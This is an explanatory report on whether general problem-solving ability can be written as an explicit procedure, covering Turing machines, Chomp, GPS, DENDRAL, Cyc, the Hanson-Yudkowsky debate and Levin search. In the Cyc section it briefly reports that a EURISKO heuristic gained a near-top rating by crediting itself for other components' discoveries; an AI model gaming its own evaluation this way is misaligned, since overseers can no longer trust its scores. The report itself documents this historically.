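# Can general problem-solving ability be specified by a constructive procedure?

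## What it means to specify an ability by a procedure

General problem-solving ability is the ability to solve problems of many kinds, including kinds that the solver's makers did not foresee. A constructive procedure is a finite set of explicit steps that a machine can carry out to produce a desired result. For example, anybody who follows the steps of long division gets the quotient. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists have asked whether somebody could write out such steps for general problem-solving ability, or whether a system can acquire it only by learning. The word "intelligence" doesn't help much in stating the question, because its definition is disputed. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six definitions, including efficiency in learning (the idea behind the computer scientist François Chollet's definition), and finds that none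 is widely accepted.

The question has three readings. Someone may claim to have written the ability itself, as a program whose steps solve the problems, which requires knowing how to solve them. Someone else may claim only to have written a learner, which lacks the ability at first and acquires it from experience. This requires knowing only how to tell better performance from worse and how to change the system accordingly. Finally, a mathematician may prove that a system with the ability exists without being able to produce it or a learner that would become it. Such a proof may require neither kind of knowledge.

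### Effective procedures

The standard account of an explicit step comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who works out a number with pencil and paper. At each moment the machine is in one of a finite number of conditions and reads one square of a paper tape. For each pairing of condition and symbol, a table specifies whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Logicians call a procedure effective if such a machine can carry it out. Turing's first example uses four conditions to print 010101... forever. The machine prints 0 and moves right in the first condition, moves right in the second, prints 1 and moves right in the third, and moves right and returns to the first condition in the fourth.

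Turing conceded that no theorem could show that his tables cover everything a human calculator does, so he appealed to intuition. In one of his arguments, the person does a single step at a sitting, writes a note on how to continue, then goes away and forgets the work. If the notes always suffice, the note and the tape together determine each next step, and a machine can take over. Turing also designed a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine by reading that machine's table from its tape, but someone still has to supply the table.

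The length of a table is one measure of how much there is to write down. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Turing encoded his machine for printing 010101... as a 47-digit whole number. A string of a million alternating digits has low complexity because its program needs only the alternating rule and a stopping point. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its complexity is close to a million bits.

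By Turing's definition, every trained neural network is also a program. A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, which a training process sets. A computer then evaluates the formula by ordinary arithmetic, which a patient clerk could also do on paper. A procedure therefore exists for whatever networks can do, but this does not settle the report's question, because the existence of a program is a very weak condition. For any finite list of questions with definite answers, there is a program that prints the right answers in order, even if nobody knows them. The harder question is whether a person could have written the program or could state the principle on which it works. A system can be competent, meaning that it reliably succeeds at a kind of task, without anyone being able to state how it does so. For this reason, Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based,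 and General Intelligence*, calls the products of learning black boxes and contrasts them with solvers, which are programs that compute an answer from an explicit description of the problem.

Even a small program can be hard to work out from its outputs. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, mentions a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Turing had written the program and knew its principle, but a trained network may have no author with that knowledge.

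Being able to solve each problem of a kind is also different from having one procedure that solves them all. In the 1936 paper, Turing numbered his machines and considered the sequence whose nth digit is 1 if n encodes a machine that prints digits forever, and 0 otherwise. He proved that no machine can compute this sequence. He added that people might, for all anyone then knew, be able to calculate as many of its digits as they liked, "but not by a uniform process". After a while, they would need an essentially new method to get more digits. If people could keep finding new methods without limit, no constructive procedure would match them, but nobody has shown that people can do this.

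### Chomp: a strategy that exists and that nobody can state

A non-constructive proof shows that something exists without giving a way to produce it. The game of Chomp provides a small example. Two players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose top-left square is poisoned. They take turns choosing a remaining square and eating it, together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

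In Chomp, the first player can always win on any bar larger than a single square. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives the usual proof. It relies on Zermelo's theorem, which *Hanf numbers for poset games* (2025) also takes as its premise: in a finite game of this type, without draws, one of the players must have a winning strategy. If the first player can win by opening with only the bottom-right square, the claim holds. Otherwise, the second player has a winning reply to that opening. But any reply eats a block that would have included the bottom-right square, so the first player could have reached the same position, and won, by eating that block on the first move. The proof shows that a winning first move exists but does not identify it.

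The winning strategy is easy to state for square bars and for bars with two rows. On a square bar, the first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves an L with two arms of equal length and the poisoned square at the corner. Each time the second player shortens one arm, the first player shortens the other to match, until only the poisoned square is left for the second player. Padhi (2026) proves that this strategy wins in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*. On a bar with two rows, the first player eats the bottom-right square and, after every reply, leaves the top row one square longer than the bottom row. *The game of Chomp*, a reference page by A. E. Brouwer, credits both solutions to Schuh and Gale.

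No such general strategy is known for other rectangles. Garg (2026) notes in *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* that the complete structure of the losing positions is known only in special cases. Results for three-row bars fall between a proof that a winning strategy exists and a strategy one could teach. Sheiner (2026) proved in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* that every three-row bar has exactly one winning opening, which settled for those bars a question Gale asked in 1974. The proof was checked in Lean. It uses a recurrence that computes each losing position from earlier ones, so a computer can find the winning opening for a given width without a direct formula. Uniqueness can fail on larger bars, since the 8 by 10 bar has two winning openings and Padhi reports three for the 10 by 42 bar.

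Every bar has a laborious constructive procedure, which works backwards from the end of the game and marks each position as won or lost. Padhi used it to solve the 10 by 45 bar, which has about 29 billion positions, in under half an hour. Padhi's mathematics and code came largely from a language model, and Padhi checked the results against brute-force search and published cases. Ekhad and Zeilberger posed the 1001 by 1003 bar as a challenge, but its number of positions has some 600 digits, and Padhi left it unsolved. A one-line program that prints a winning bite for that bar certainly exists, but nobody knows which of the roughly one million candidates (one for each square) is correct.

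A problem is intractable if a machine can solve it, but the time needed in the worst case grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. It is not known whether Chomp is intractable. Bodwin and Grossman studied a wider class of games, in which players remove elements from an ordered set that need not form a rectangle but still has one element, like the corner square, that every move removes. The stealing argument works for all of these games, but finding a winning first move in them is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect that PSPACE-hard problems have no fast method, but no one has proved this. Chomp's rectangles are a special case and may be easier.

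Bodwin and Grossman also show how little information about the winning strategy an existence proof of this type may contain. Adding a preliminary move that lets the first player choose which side to play gives that player a winning strategy in any game without draws, but finding the strategy is exactly as hard as working out who wins the original game.

When exhaustive search takes too long, solvers use heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often shortens the search for a solution but guarantees nothing. For example, someone lost in a maze may choose whichever passage leads towards the exit, which usually helps but sometimes ends at a wall. Geffner explains that heuristics in planning programs follow the old idea of solving a simpler version of the problem and using its solution as a guide. The person in the maze is in effect using the solution to a maze without walls, which is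 to walk straight to the exit.

### Turing's child machine

A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses data or experience to change a system so that it performs better. The last section of Turing's 1950 paper is probably the first clear statement in print of the proposal to write a program that learns an ability instead of programming the ability directly. He had been working toward this idea for some years. Kube-Dojo's *The Imitation Game*, an online history, traces learning from experience to a 1947 lecture, and education by rewards and punishments to a 1948 report that remained unpublished for two decades.

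Turing wanted a machine that could do well in the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. He guessed that playing satisfactorily would take at most a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people might write a billion in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. So he proposed to write a program for the mind of a child and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that so little mechanism would be easy to program.

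Part of the machine's education could use a very simple learning algorithm. A reward signal makes the machine more likely to repeat what it just did, and a punishment signal makes it less likely. For example, a machine that answers yes or no at random would answer yes more often after being rewarded for it. Turing saw that this would not be enough, because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the machine can receive. He wanted a second channel, perhaps a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. He left open whether the machine should start out nearly empty or with a complete system of logical inference built in.

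The choice matters because a learner with no built-in preferences cannot generalise. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some of those rules over others. In Chomp, for example, one family of positions consists of a bar with three full rows and a tail of single squares hanging below the first column. For rows of two, three, four, five and six squares, the tail that leaves the player to move in a lost position has 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 squares. A learner that prefers straight lines will predict 11 for rows of seven, but Padhi computed the true value as 12. A different bias would have done better here and worse elsewhere, and by the no-free-lunch theorem no bias is best over all possible problems.

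Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, compare it with another and keep the better. This process resembles evolution but would be faster, because a person can trace the cause of a weakness and choose the next change accordingly. Turing had little evidence of his own, since he had taught one such machine only a few things, by a method he thought too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

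Turing also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that the rules of learning stay fixed, while learning changes other rules that are less ambitious and more temporary. This makes writing a learner harder to distinguish from writing an ability than it seems. A fixed learner run on a fixed record of lessons forms a finite set of steps that ends in the ability, which is a constructive procedure by the 1936 definition. The claim that people can only grow general problem-solving ability, and never program it, must therefore be the narrower claim that nobody can write it from an understanding of how to solve the problems. Turing expected such understanding to be missing, and wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

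Hand-written problem solvers and universal search test whether anyone can write down the ability itself. Researchers who study the inside of trained networks ask whether a learned skill contains a rule that someone could have written. The ARC puzzles, a set of visual reasoning problems, provide a comparison between hand-written search and trained models. The Ingenia theorem, a claimed proof that learning cannot reach general ability, and the experiments in which expertise hinders people or networks at new tasks both concern the learner. Shane Legg's theorem that strong predictors exist but cannot be simple bears on how wide the gap can be between proving that a predictor exists and being able to write one down.

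## Writing the method or the knowledge by hand: GPS, DENDRAL and Cyc

The most direct way to specify general problem-solving ability is to write a program that has it. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, working with the RAND Corporation, began writing the General Problem Solver (GPS) with this aim. They put the problem-solving method and the description of a particular kind of problem in separate parts of the program, so that a user could apply the same method to a different subject. Later programmers came to believe that the method mattered less than the knowledge it used, and some tried to write down that knowledge instead.

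### The General Problem Solver

GPS searches for a path from one state to another. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an operator is an action that turns one state into another. Most operators can be applied only to states that meet certain conditions. The user also lists the possible kinds of difference between two states, ranks them by importance, and fills in a table that links each kind to the operators likely to reduce it.

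Newell and Simon illustrated the idea with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the present state and the desired one is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car's battery is dead, so the parent now has the smaller problem of getting a new one. A repair shop can provide it, but the parent may first have to solve another problem to get the shop's help. The process continues until the parent reaches a step that nothing prevents.

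GPS does this with three types of goal. Given the goal of transforming one state into another, it compares the two, picks the most important difference and sets the goal of reducing it. To reduce a difference, it looks up an operator in the table and sets the goal of applying it. To apply an operator, it checks whether the present state meets the operator's conditions. If so, it carries out the operator. If not, it sets a new goal of transforming the present state into one that meets them, and works on that goal in the same way. This procedure is called means-ends analysis. Course notes from the University of Texas at Austin describe GPS as a generalised search through states that should be more efficient than a blind search because it attends to differences.

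GPS also needs a way to abandon unpromising subgoals. The reference page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a trace in which the program has to rewrite a logical formula as "(Q or P) and R". GPS tries one rule, but the formula does not have the form the rule requires. It sets the subgoal of removing this mismatch, then rejects the subgoal because it is no easier than a goal already on the list. A different rule produces "(P or Q) and R", and swapping P and Q completes the proof.

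The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the whole loop. Three disks of different sizes sit on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move them all to peg C, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A state records which of the three pegs each disk is on, so there are 27 states. Each operator moves one disk to another peg and is allowed only if neither peg holds a smaller disk. A difference is a disk on the wrong peg, and the table links it to the operators that move that disk. The user ranks a misplaced large disk as the most important difference and a misplaced small disk as the least important.

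GPS starts by comparing the first state with the last. The most important difference is that the large disk is on A instead of C, so GPS sets the goal of moving it to C. The other two disks are in the way, so GPS sets the subgoal of reaching a state in which both are on B. Now the most important difference is the position of the medium disk, but the small disk blocks it and must go to C first. Nothing blocks the small disk, so GPS makes its first move and then returns to the goals it postponed.

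| Move | Disk | From | To | What the move achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | A | C | lets the medium disk go to B |
| 2 | medium | A | B | uncovers the large disk |
| 3 | small | C | B | clears peg C |
| 4 | large | A | C | removes the most important difference |
| 5 | small | B | A | lets the medium disk go to C |
| 6 | medium | B | C | removes the next difference |
| 7 | small | A | C | removes the last difference |

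Seven moves are the fewest possible, and GPS never has to take one back. This is due to the ranking of the differences. Each subgoal concerns a smaller disk than the goal it serves, so the chain of subgoals must end, and once the large disk is on C, no later goal disturbs it. If the user had ranked the small disk first, GPS would treat moving the small disk as harder than moving the large one, and the rule from the logic trace would make GPS reject the subgoals it needs.

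In their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, George Ernst and Newell tested how widely the method applied by running the program on eleven kinds of task. Six were puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals, a monkey who must reach bananas, a father and his sons crossing a river, three coins to turn over, and measuring out water with jugs. The others were symbolic integration, proof in predicate logic, parsing sentences, continuing a series of letters, and the seven bridges of Königsberg. GPS solved simple instances of all but the bridge problem, which asks for a walk that crosses every bridge exactly once. No such walk exists, and GPS could not prove a task impossible.

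GPS handled an unusually wide range of problems for its time, but its performance was modest. By 1961 James Slagle's specialised program SAINT had solved most of the integrals he gave it from university calculus examinations, while GPS could solve only easy ones. On larger, non-puzzle problems, the number of possible paths grew too quickly for GPS to search.

For every task, Ernst and Newell had to choose how to represent the states, write the operators with their conditions, and define and rank the differences. For some tasks, they also had to extend the language GPS uses to describe problems. Simon later gave a similar list of what GPS needs before it can start: a test for the solution, terms for describing states, and operators with conditions.

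Some of this work is needed to state any problem, and human solvers also need to be told the rules of a puzzle. But the ranking of the differences is not part of the rules of the Tower of Hanoi, and a person who sees that the large disk should come first has already done much of the thinking. Ernst and a later colleague, Goldstein, wrote a program that could work out suitable differences for some puzzles from a description of the operators. A person therefore need not always supply the differences, but a person still had to write the description. The loop of means-ends analysis is general in the same way as the mathematician George Polya's advice to students. Both apply almost everywhere, but someone has to work out how they apply in each case.

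### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon drew a much bolder conclusion from GPS and its relatives. In their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, they proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A physical symbol system, in their terms, is a machine that holds symbols as physical patterns, combines them into expressions and turns those expressions into new ones, as a computer running a chess program does. They were claiming that a symbol system of the right size and organisation can behave with general intelligence, and that anything that behaves this way, including a person, is a symbol system.

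They offered it as a hypothesis to test by experiment and had two kinds of evidence for it. People solving hard puzzles in the laboratory seemed to work step by step, choosing a promising option and backing up at dead ends. Programs that followed similar steps could solve the same puzzles. Other early programs handled algebra word problems, checkers and simple conversation, which encouraged the belief that symbol manipulation could be extended to any intelligent activity.

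The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the necessity half, arguing that experts mostly act on trained intuition and search step by step only when it fails, so rules taken from people puzzling something out would miss most of human skill. Neural networks that solve problems without readable internal symbols are also evidence against necessity, unless the numbers in a network count as symbols too. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out in 1994 that if those numbers do count, the sufficiency half becomes true almost by definition, because a universal computer can simulate anything that can take digital form. It then no longer favours programs like GPS over networks.

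So the hypothesis is interesting only for symbols that stand for something a person can name, such as a disk or a peg. Even then, to claim sufficiency is to claim only that a suitable program exists. Proving it would still leave us to find the program, just as the proof that the first player can win at Chomp doesn't provide a winning strategy.

### DENDRAL and the price of generality

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, took a different approach in the 1960s. With the philosopher Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, he built Heuristic DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements, mainly its mass spectrum. To produce the spectrum, an instrument breaks up a sample with an electron beam and records how abundant the fragments of each weight are. The chemist then has to infer how the atoms were joined. In *On Generality and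 Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg used the program's history to examine what a program loses by being more general.

DENDRAL began with a general method. Its Structure Generator, which contains no theory of mass spectra, lists every chemically plausible arrangement of a given set of atoms, in order and without duplicates. Its Predictor then computes the spectrum each candidate should produce and compares it with the data. Together they can in principle handle any molecule within DENDRAL's range, which in the paper meant molecules without rings.

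This worked on small molecules. The amino acid threonine has 1,758 possible arrangements if valence is the only constraint, of which 238 are chemically plausible. The generator used a crude theory of fragmentation to prune the list as it grew and produced only two candidates, and the Predictor ranked the right one first. Leucine was harder, with about 10,000 possible arrangements. The generator still produced 288 candidates, and the right answer tied for second place. The program could not handle larger molecules, because the generator produced too many candidates and each test took too much computing time.

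Under the crude theory, DENDRAL discards a fragment if the data contain no peak at its weight. For example, a cluster of two carbon, three hydrogen and two oxygen atoms weighs 59 units, so DENDRAL drops every structure built on it if there is no peak at 59. The theory worked for amino acids but failed on more complicated families. Feigenbaum and his colleagues next tried consulting the full theory in the Predictor at every step. This also failed, because each consultation took too much computation and there were too many of them. The full theory is also strongest about the ends of a molecule, while the generator builds from the centre outwards, so the theory was most useful late in the process, when ruling out a structure saved the least work.

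The solution was a new component, the Planner, which holds rules for particular chemical families and applies them before the search begins. Ketones, for instance, contain a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom, and the pair weighs 28 units. A ketone can break on either side of this pair. Each break can produce a fragment that includes the pair, so the weights of these two fragments add up to the weight of the molecule plus 28. Two high peaks with that sum therefore suggest a ketone, and the generator can treat the pair as a single fixed unit. For 4-nonanone, a ketone with nine carbon atoms, this reduced 1,936 plausible structures to four, with the right one ranked first.

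For amines, which contain nitrogen and have far more possible structures, the program relied almost entirely on its specialised methods. The formula of one amine with twenty carbon atoms allows 14,715,813 structures. The mass spectrum alone reduced these to 1,284,792, and adding the number of methyl groups, found by nuclear magnetic resonance, left only one. The amine problems took about half a second each on average, compared with a few minutes for the ketones and ethers. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialised methods could be up to 30,000 times faster on such problems than the program's most general methods.

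From results like these they proposed that the more general a method is, the less powerful it is. The reason Newell had given in 1969 was that every extra condition in the statement of a problem gives a solver something more to exploit. For example, a method that must work for all molecules cannot use the fact that the molecule at hand is an amine. According to a note with Feigenbaum's initials in Stanford's library catalogue, the paper by Feigenbaum and colleagues was the first to publish the slogan "knowledge is power" as a generalisation from DENDRAL.

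The figure of 30,000 is an estimate for one field. Some of the success with amines came from the extra measurement, because without it the specialists often left thousands of candidates. DENDRAL's uneven results are harder to dismiss. It matched or beat the best human analysts on a few families of molecules but performed like a novice, or worse, on most of chemistry.

### The big switch

If specialists do so much better, a general solver might just be a collection of them, with a selector that recognises the kind of problem and passes it to the right specialist. Ernst and Newell had called this "the big switch hypothesis". Human expertise gives it some support, because a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well, and people solve problems rather weakly outside their own fields.

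DENDRAL has such a switch at the front of the Planner. Unless a chemist sets it, the program guesses which unusual atom the molecule contains and calls the matching specialist. If none of that specialist's patterns fits the data, the program makes another guess. The switch's default position, for molecules that belong to no known family, calls the general search. Feigenbaum and colleagues thought this position might be the most important one.

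The default matters even more when a problem is of a kind that nobody foresaw. A fixed set of specialists covers only the kinds its designers had in mind. The default must handle all the others, and there the solver is only as good as its weak general method. Adding specialists to the switch only postpones this difficulty, unless something can make new ones as they are needed. Someone must also specify how the selector recognises each kind of problem. Feigenbaum and colleagues left that question for another paper.

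Chemists and programmers at first worked out the Planner's rules together, slowly and by hand. The DENDRAL group then partly solved the shortage of specialists by writing a Planning Rule Generator, which derives the rules for a family of molecules from the general theory of mass spectrometry. It produced specialists for amines, ethers, alcohols and two families of sulphur compounds. The system could thus do the demanding computation from the general theory once per family instead of once per molecule.

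But the rule generator faced the same trade-off. It was powerful for one broad class of molecules and useless for all others, and its designers thought molecules with rings might require a new one. They wondered whether a higher-level program could generate rule generators. They closed by suggesting that people may be general because they can learn specialties as needed. A program with that ability would be a learner written by hand, closer to Turing's child machine than to GPS.

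### Cyc: writing down what everyone knows

DENDRAL's knowledge covered a part of chemistry. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down the knowledge that nearly every adult has about the everyday world. Two of his earlier programs had stalled. One of them, the Automated Mathematician, described in his 1976 doctoral thesis, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics for combining and judging concepts. It arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, then stopped finding interesting concepts. Lenat and John Seely Brown later traced part of its success to the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a mathematical function often yields another sensible function, so a good deal of mathematical knowledge had entered the program unnoticed.

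Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also invent and revise heuristics. It helped him design the fleets of imaginary warships that won a national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. He inspected its results each morning, removing bad heuristics and adding new ones. One heuristic had earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program found something valuable. EURISKO also eventually stopped making new discoveries. Lenat concluded that people keep having new ideas because they can draw analogies from an enormous amount of ordinary knowledge, as when a doctor thinks of surrounding an infection the way an army surrounds an enemy.

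Lenat and Feigenbaum presented the general argument in a 1987 conference paper. Knowledge is often the saved result of a search. Most people know about electricity although few have flown a kite in a thunderstorm, and remembering the result takes much less work than finding it again. Little of what we know can be made general enough to apply in every field without losing most of its power, so someone with only general methods has too few constraints on the search. When specific knowledge runs out, a solver can fall back on more general knowledge or on an analogy with a distant subject, and both require a broad stock of facts.

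In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) describes the plan for Cyc, which was to write facts about the world as statements of logic and then find ways to piece them together into conclusions, an approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. Lenat (1995) gave examples of these facts, which encyclopedias leave out because readers already know them: a person has to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

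One early exercise was to make Cyc understand two sentences, "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." The team had to supply facts about death, time, war and France, and about why a general might mourn his enemy. Small errors in such facts can lead a program to odd conclusions. A researcher on another project represented falling as gravity carrying something downward. His program also had a rule that anyone who falls into a river, cannot swim and has no friends nearby will drown, and it concluded that gravity had drowned.

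Lenat planned for people to enter facts by hand until Cyc understood ordinary text well enough to learn by reading, and later it would learn by experiment. He compared the manual work to priming a pump. In 1990 he expected the change to come by 1995, but in 1995 he expected it within another ten years. Liu's *Cyc*, a long history of the project published in 2025, gives the largest totals.

| Date | Size of the knowledge base | Effort and cost |
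|---|---|---|
| 1985 (plan) | 30,000 encyclopedia articles | about 150 person-years |
| 1989 | about 1 million assertions, by the team's estimate 0.1% of common sense | – |
| 1995 | about 1 million assertions, re-entered in a new logical language | 100 person-years |
| 2001 | – | about 500 person-years and $50 million |
| 2025 | about 30 million assertions | about 2,000 person-years and $200 million |

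The number of assertions is a poor measure of how much Cyc can conclude. If it contained 10,000 rules of biological classification, stating that no mouse is a moose, and the same for every other pair of groups, would take on the order of a hundred million more rules. A single rule can replace them by treating any two groups as separate unless one is known to include the other. Some common sense therefore compresses extremely well, but the peanut butter fact compresses less well because somebody has to specify which things behave like peanut butter and which behave like tables.

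Cyc was meant to replace method with knowledge, but it still needed a method for using that knowledge. Its builders met the trade-off that DENDRAL's builders had described. A general engine for logical inference was too slow, so they added specialised engines for particular kinds of reasoning, and the system had to select among them. There were about twenty of these engines by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100.

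By 2016 Cyc was available commercially. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company named Lucid was using it with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request, such as one for patients who had bacteria after a certain heart operation, and the system was meant to show its reasoning for each match. Lucid was also working with banks and developing a personal assistant. Liu concludes that all the known commercial uses of Cyc rely on standard techniques for expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, which firms such as Oracle and IBM also sell. Liu finds no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage.

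Lenat died in Austin on 31 August 2023 (Erdem 2023, *Douglas B. Lenat*). By then Cycorp, the company he founded to develop Cyc, was unusually stable financially for a small technology firm, and it had supported itself entirely through commercial work since 2016. OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, had closed. In 2025, Liu found no sign that Cyc was learning on its own in the way Lenat had predicted.

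People who sympathise with the project think its goal was right. In 2001 the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, a former adviser, called a knowledge base of all common sense "absolutely critical" for the field, though he disagreed with parts of Lenat's technical approach. Wolfram agrees with Lenat that useful AI must have a great deal of knowledge of the world built in, and considers encoding and using that knowledge the difficult part. In the last year of Lenat's life, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that language models reason unreliably and would benefit from being combined with a system like Cyc, which can show each step of an argument.

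Dreyfus thought the premise was mistaken. He held that common sense is mostly skill, such as knowing how to move through a crowded room, and that no list of statements can contain it. Others concluded that general methods which exploit more computation beat hand-written knowledge in the long run, a lesson the computer scientist Richard Sutton later made famous in "The Bitter Lesson". Liu puts much of the blame on how the project was run. Lenat published little, never released the source code of his earlier programs and rejected every rival approach. Outside researchers found Cyc hard to use, and it never performed on a public benchmark.

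Because of the secrecy, there are no public tests to show whether Cyc lacked facts, had them in an unsuitable form or could not find the relevant ones in time. Cyc is also a single project with one main logical language, so its failure does not prove that a written store of common sense is impossible. It does count heavily against Lenat's forecast. In 1991 he predicted that learning would take over at about 10 million facts, but the knowledge base grew to about three times that size without the change occurring.

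### Hanson and Yudkowsky: is general intelligence compact?

In a long exchange on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly debated whether one AI project could improve its own system so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. The answer depends partly on what intelligence consists of. If a few insights into the architecture of a mind are enough, a small team might find the last one and pull far ahead. But no team could quickly assemble intelligence alone if it is mostly a large collection of separate skills and facts.

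Yudkowsky's best argument came from biology. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and they have very similar genomes and brains with the same main parts, yet only humans build cities and spacecraft. Natural selection has had too little time since then to produce a large number of new abilities. The human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Whatever makes people generally intelligent must therefore have a fairly short specification.

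Yudkowsky criticized projects like Cyc in a 2007 parable, "Artificial Addition". Engineers in an imaginary world try to build a machine that adds, but they do not understand arithmetic. They enter facts by hand, such as "seven plus six is thirteen", and when the machine fails on new sums they conclude that it needs more facts. They lack the short procedure that generates every sum. A long table of sums has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can produce it, and Yudkowsky expected that a short program could produce general intelligence too.

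Hanson replied that the comparison with chimpanzees leaves out culture. A person who grew up alone would not build a spacecraft either. A small genetic change may have made people better at copying one another, after which useful knowledge could accumulate over thousands of generations until it far exceeded what the genome holds. He also argued that most growth in technology has come from many modest improvements and only a little from grand new ideas, and he saw no reason why the tools of thought should be an exception. In a post called "I Heart CYC", he praised Lenat's project and the lesson behind it, that researchers overrate architecture and that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little.

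The genome argument establishes less than Yudkowsky wanted. A newborn cannot do algebra, so the genome briefly specifies a learner with some built-in tendencies. The adult's ability may not have an equally short description, because it also contains what the child took in from other people. The addition parable has a similar limit. Addition has a short rule, unlike the street names of a city, and the parable doesn't show which of them common sense resembles more. Hanson's evidence from economic growth may be a poor guide to the effects of a change in brains themselves, because that growth happened when many people with similar brains added to a common stock.

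In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go after a few days of playing against itself, with a fairly simple design and no human games to learn from. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, because the program hadn't needed the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that a simple tool's success at one task is weak evidence about how many tools a general intelligence would need.

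In a 2023 post, "Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?", the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn assessed the predictions from the debate. Yudkowsky clearly won on Cyc, which he had dismissed and Hanson had admired. But the leading language models had been trained on vast amounts of human writing, which fitted Hanson's emphasis on content, and 1a3orn gave Hanson a slight lead overall.

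The two results are compatible because writing a program that learns is different from writing the ability it acquires. The program that trains a language model is short compared with the text it learns from, as Yudkowsky's picture of a compact design would suggest. The trained model is enormous and acquired its content from people, as Hanson would expect, although hardly any of that content came from someone entering facts by hand. That was Lenat's method, and neither man's position required it. The size of a trained model also does not settle whether the ability is compact, since there may be a shorter program with the same ability that nobody has found.

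## Universal search: a procedure for every well-defined problem

When nobody knows how to solve a problem, a machine can try every program until one works. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) showed how to organise this search so that it is as fast as the best program it could find, apart from a constant factor. Universal search needs only a precise statement of what counts as a solution, whereas GPS needed a table of differences for each new task and Cyc needed millions of facts. This makes it the best candidate for a general problem solver that anyone has fully specified, although the size of the constant factor is a weakness.

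### Levin search

Levin search applies to problems whose solutions a machine can check quickly. For example, finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number is hard, but multiplying two proposed factors and comparing the result with the number is easy. In general, the solver is given an easily computed function g and a value x, and has to find some y for which g(y) = x. Theorem proving fits this pattern because a machine can check a finished proof line by line.

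The search runs all strings of 0s and 1s as programs in parallel, giving each program of l bits a fraction 2^-l of the computing time. It checks each answer a program prints and stops at the first correct one.

The programs' shares of the running time can't add up to more than one. If every ten-bit string were a program, the 1,024 of them, at 1/1,024 each, would leave no time for programs of other lengths. The search therefore needs a code in which no program is the beginning of a longer one, just as no complete telephone number is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the shares then add up to at most one.

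The time bound follows from the shares. Suppose some program of l bits solves the problem, and running it and checking its answer takes t steps. After N steps of the whole search, this program has had N × 2^-l steps. It finishes when that number reaches t, so the search takes at most 2^l × t steps, or fewer if another program succeeds first. Nobody has to know which program will succeed, or even that a good one exists.

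If a ten-bit program solves the problem in 50 steps, including the check, the search thus takes at most 1,024 × 50 = 51,200 steps. A real computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a version that works in rounds of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. In each round, every program that is short enough restarts and runs for its share of the steps. The ten-bit program first gets its 50 steps in the round of 65,536 steps, by the end of which all the rounds together have used 131,070. Working in rounds never takes more than four times as many steps as the ideal bound.

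The factor 2^l depends on the length of the successful program but not on the size of the problem. If a program can find the solutions to a problem and those solutions can be checked, Levin search's running time therefore grows no faster with problem size than that program's. Theorists judge speed by this growth, so a proof that a fast program exists would show that Levin search is fast too, even if the proof didn't include the program. Chedid applies this to the NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving them, but if one exists, Levin search also finds their solutions in polynomial time.

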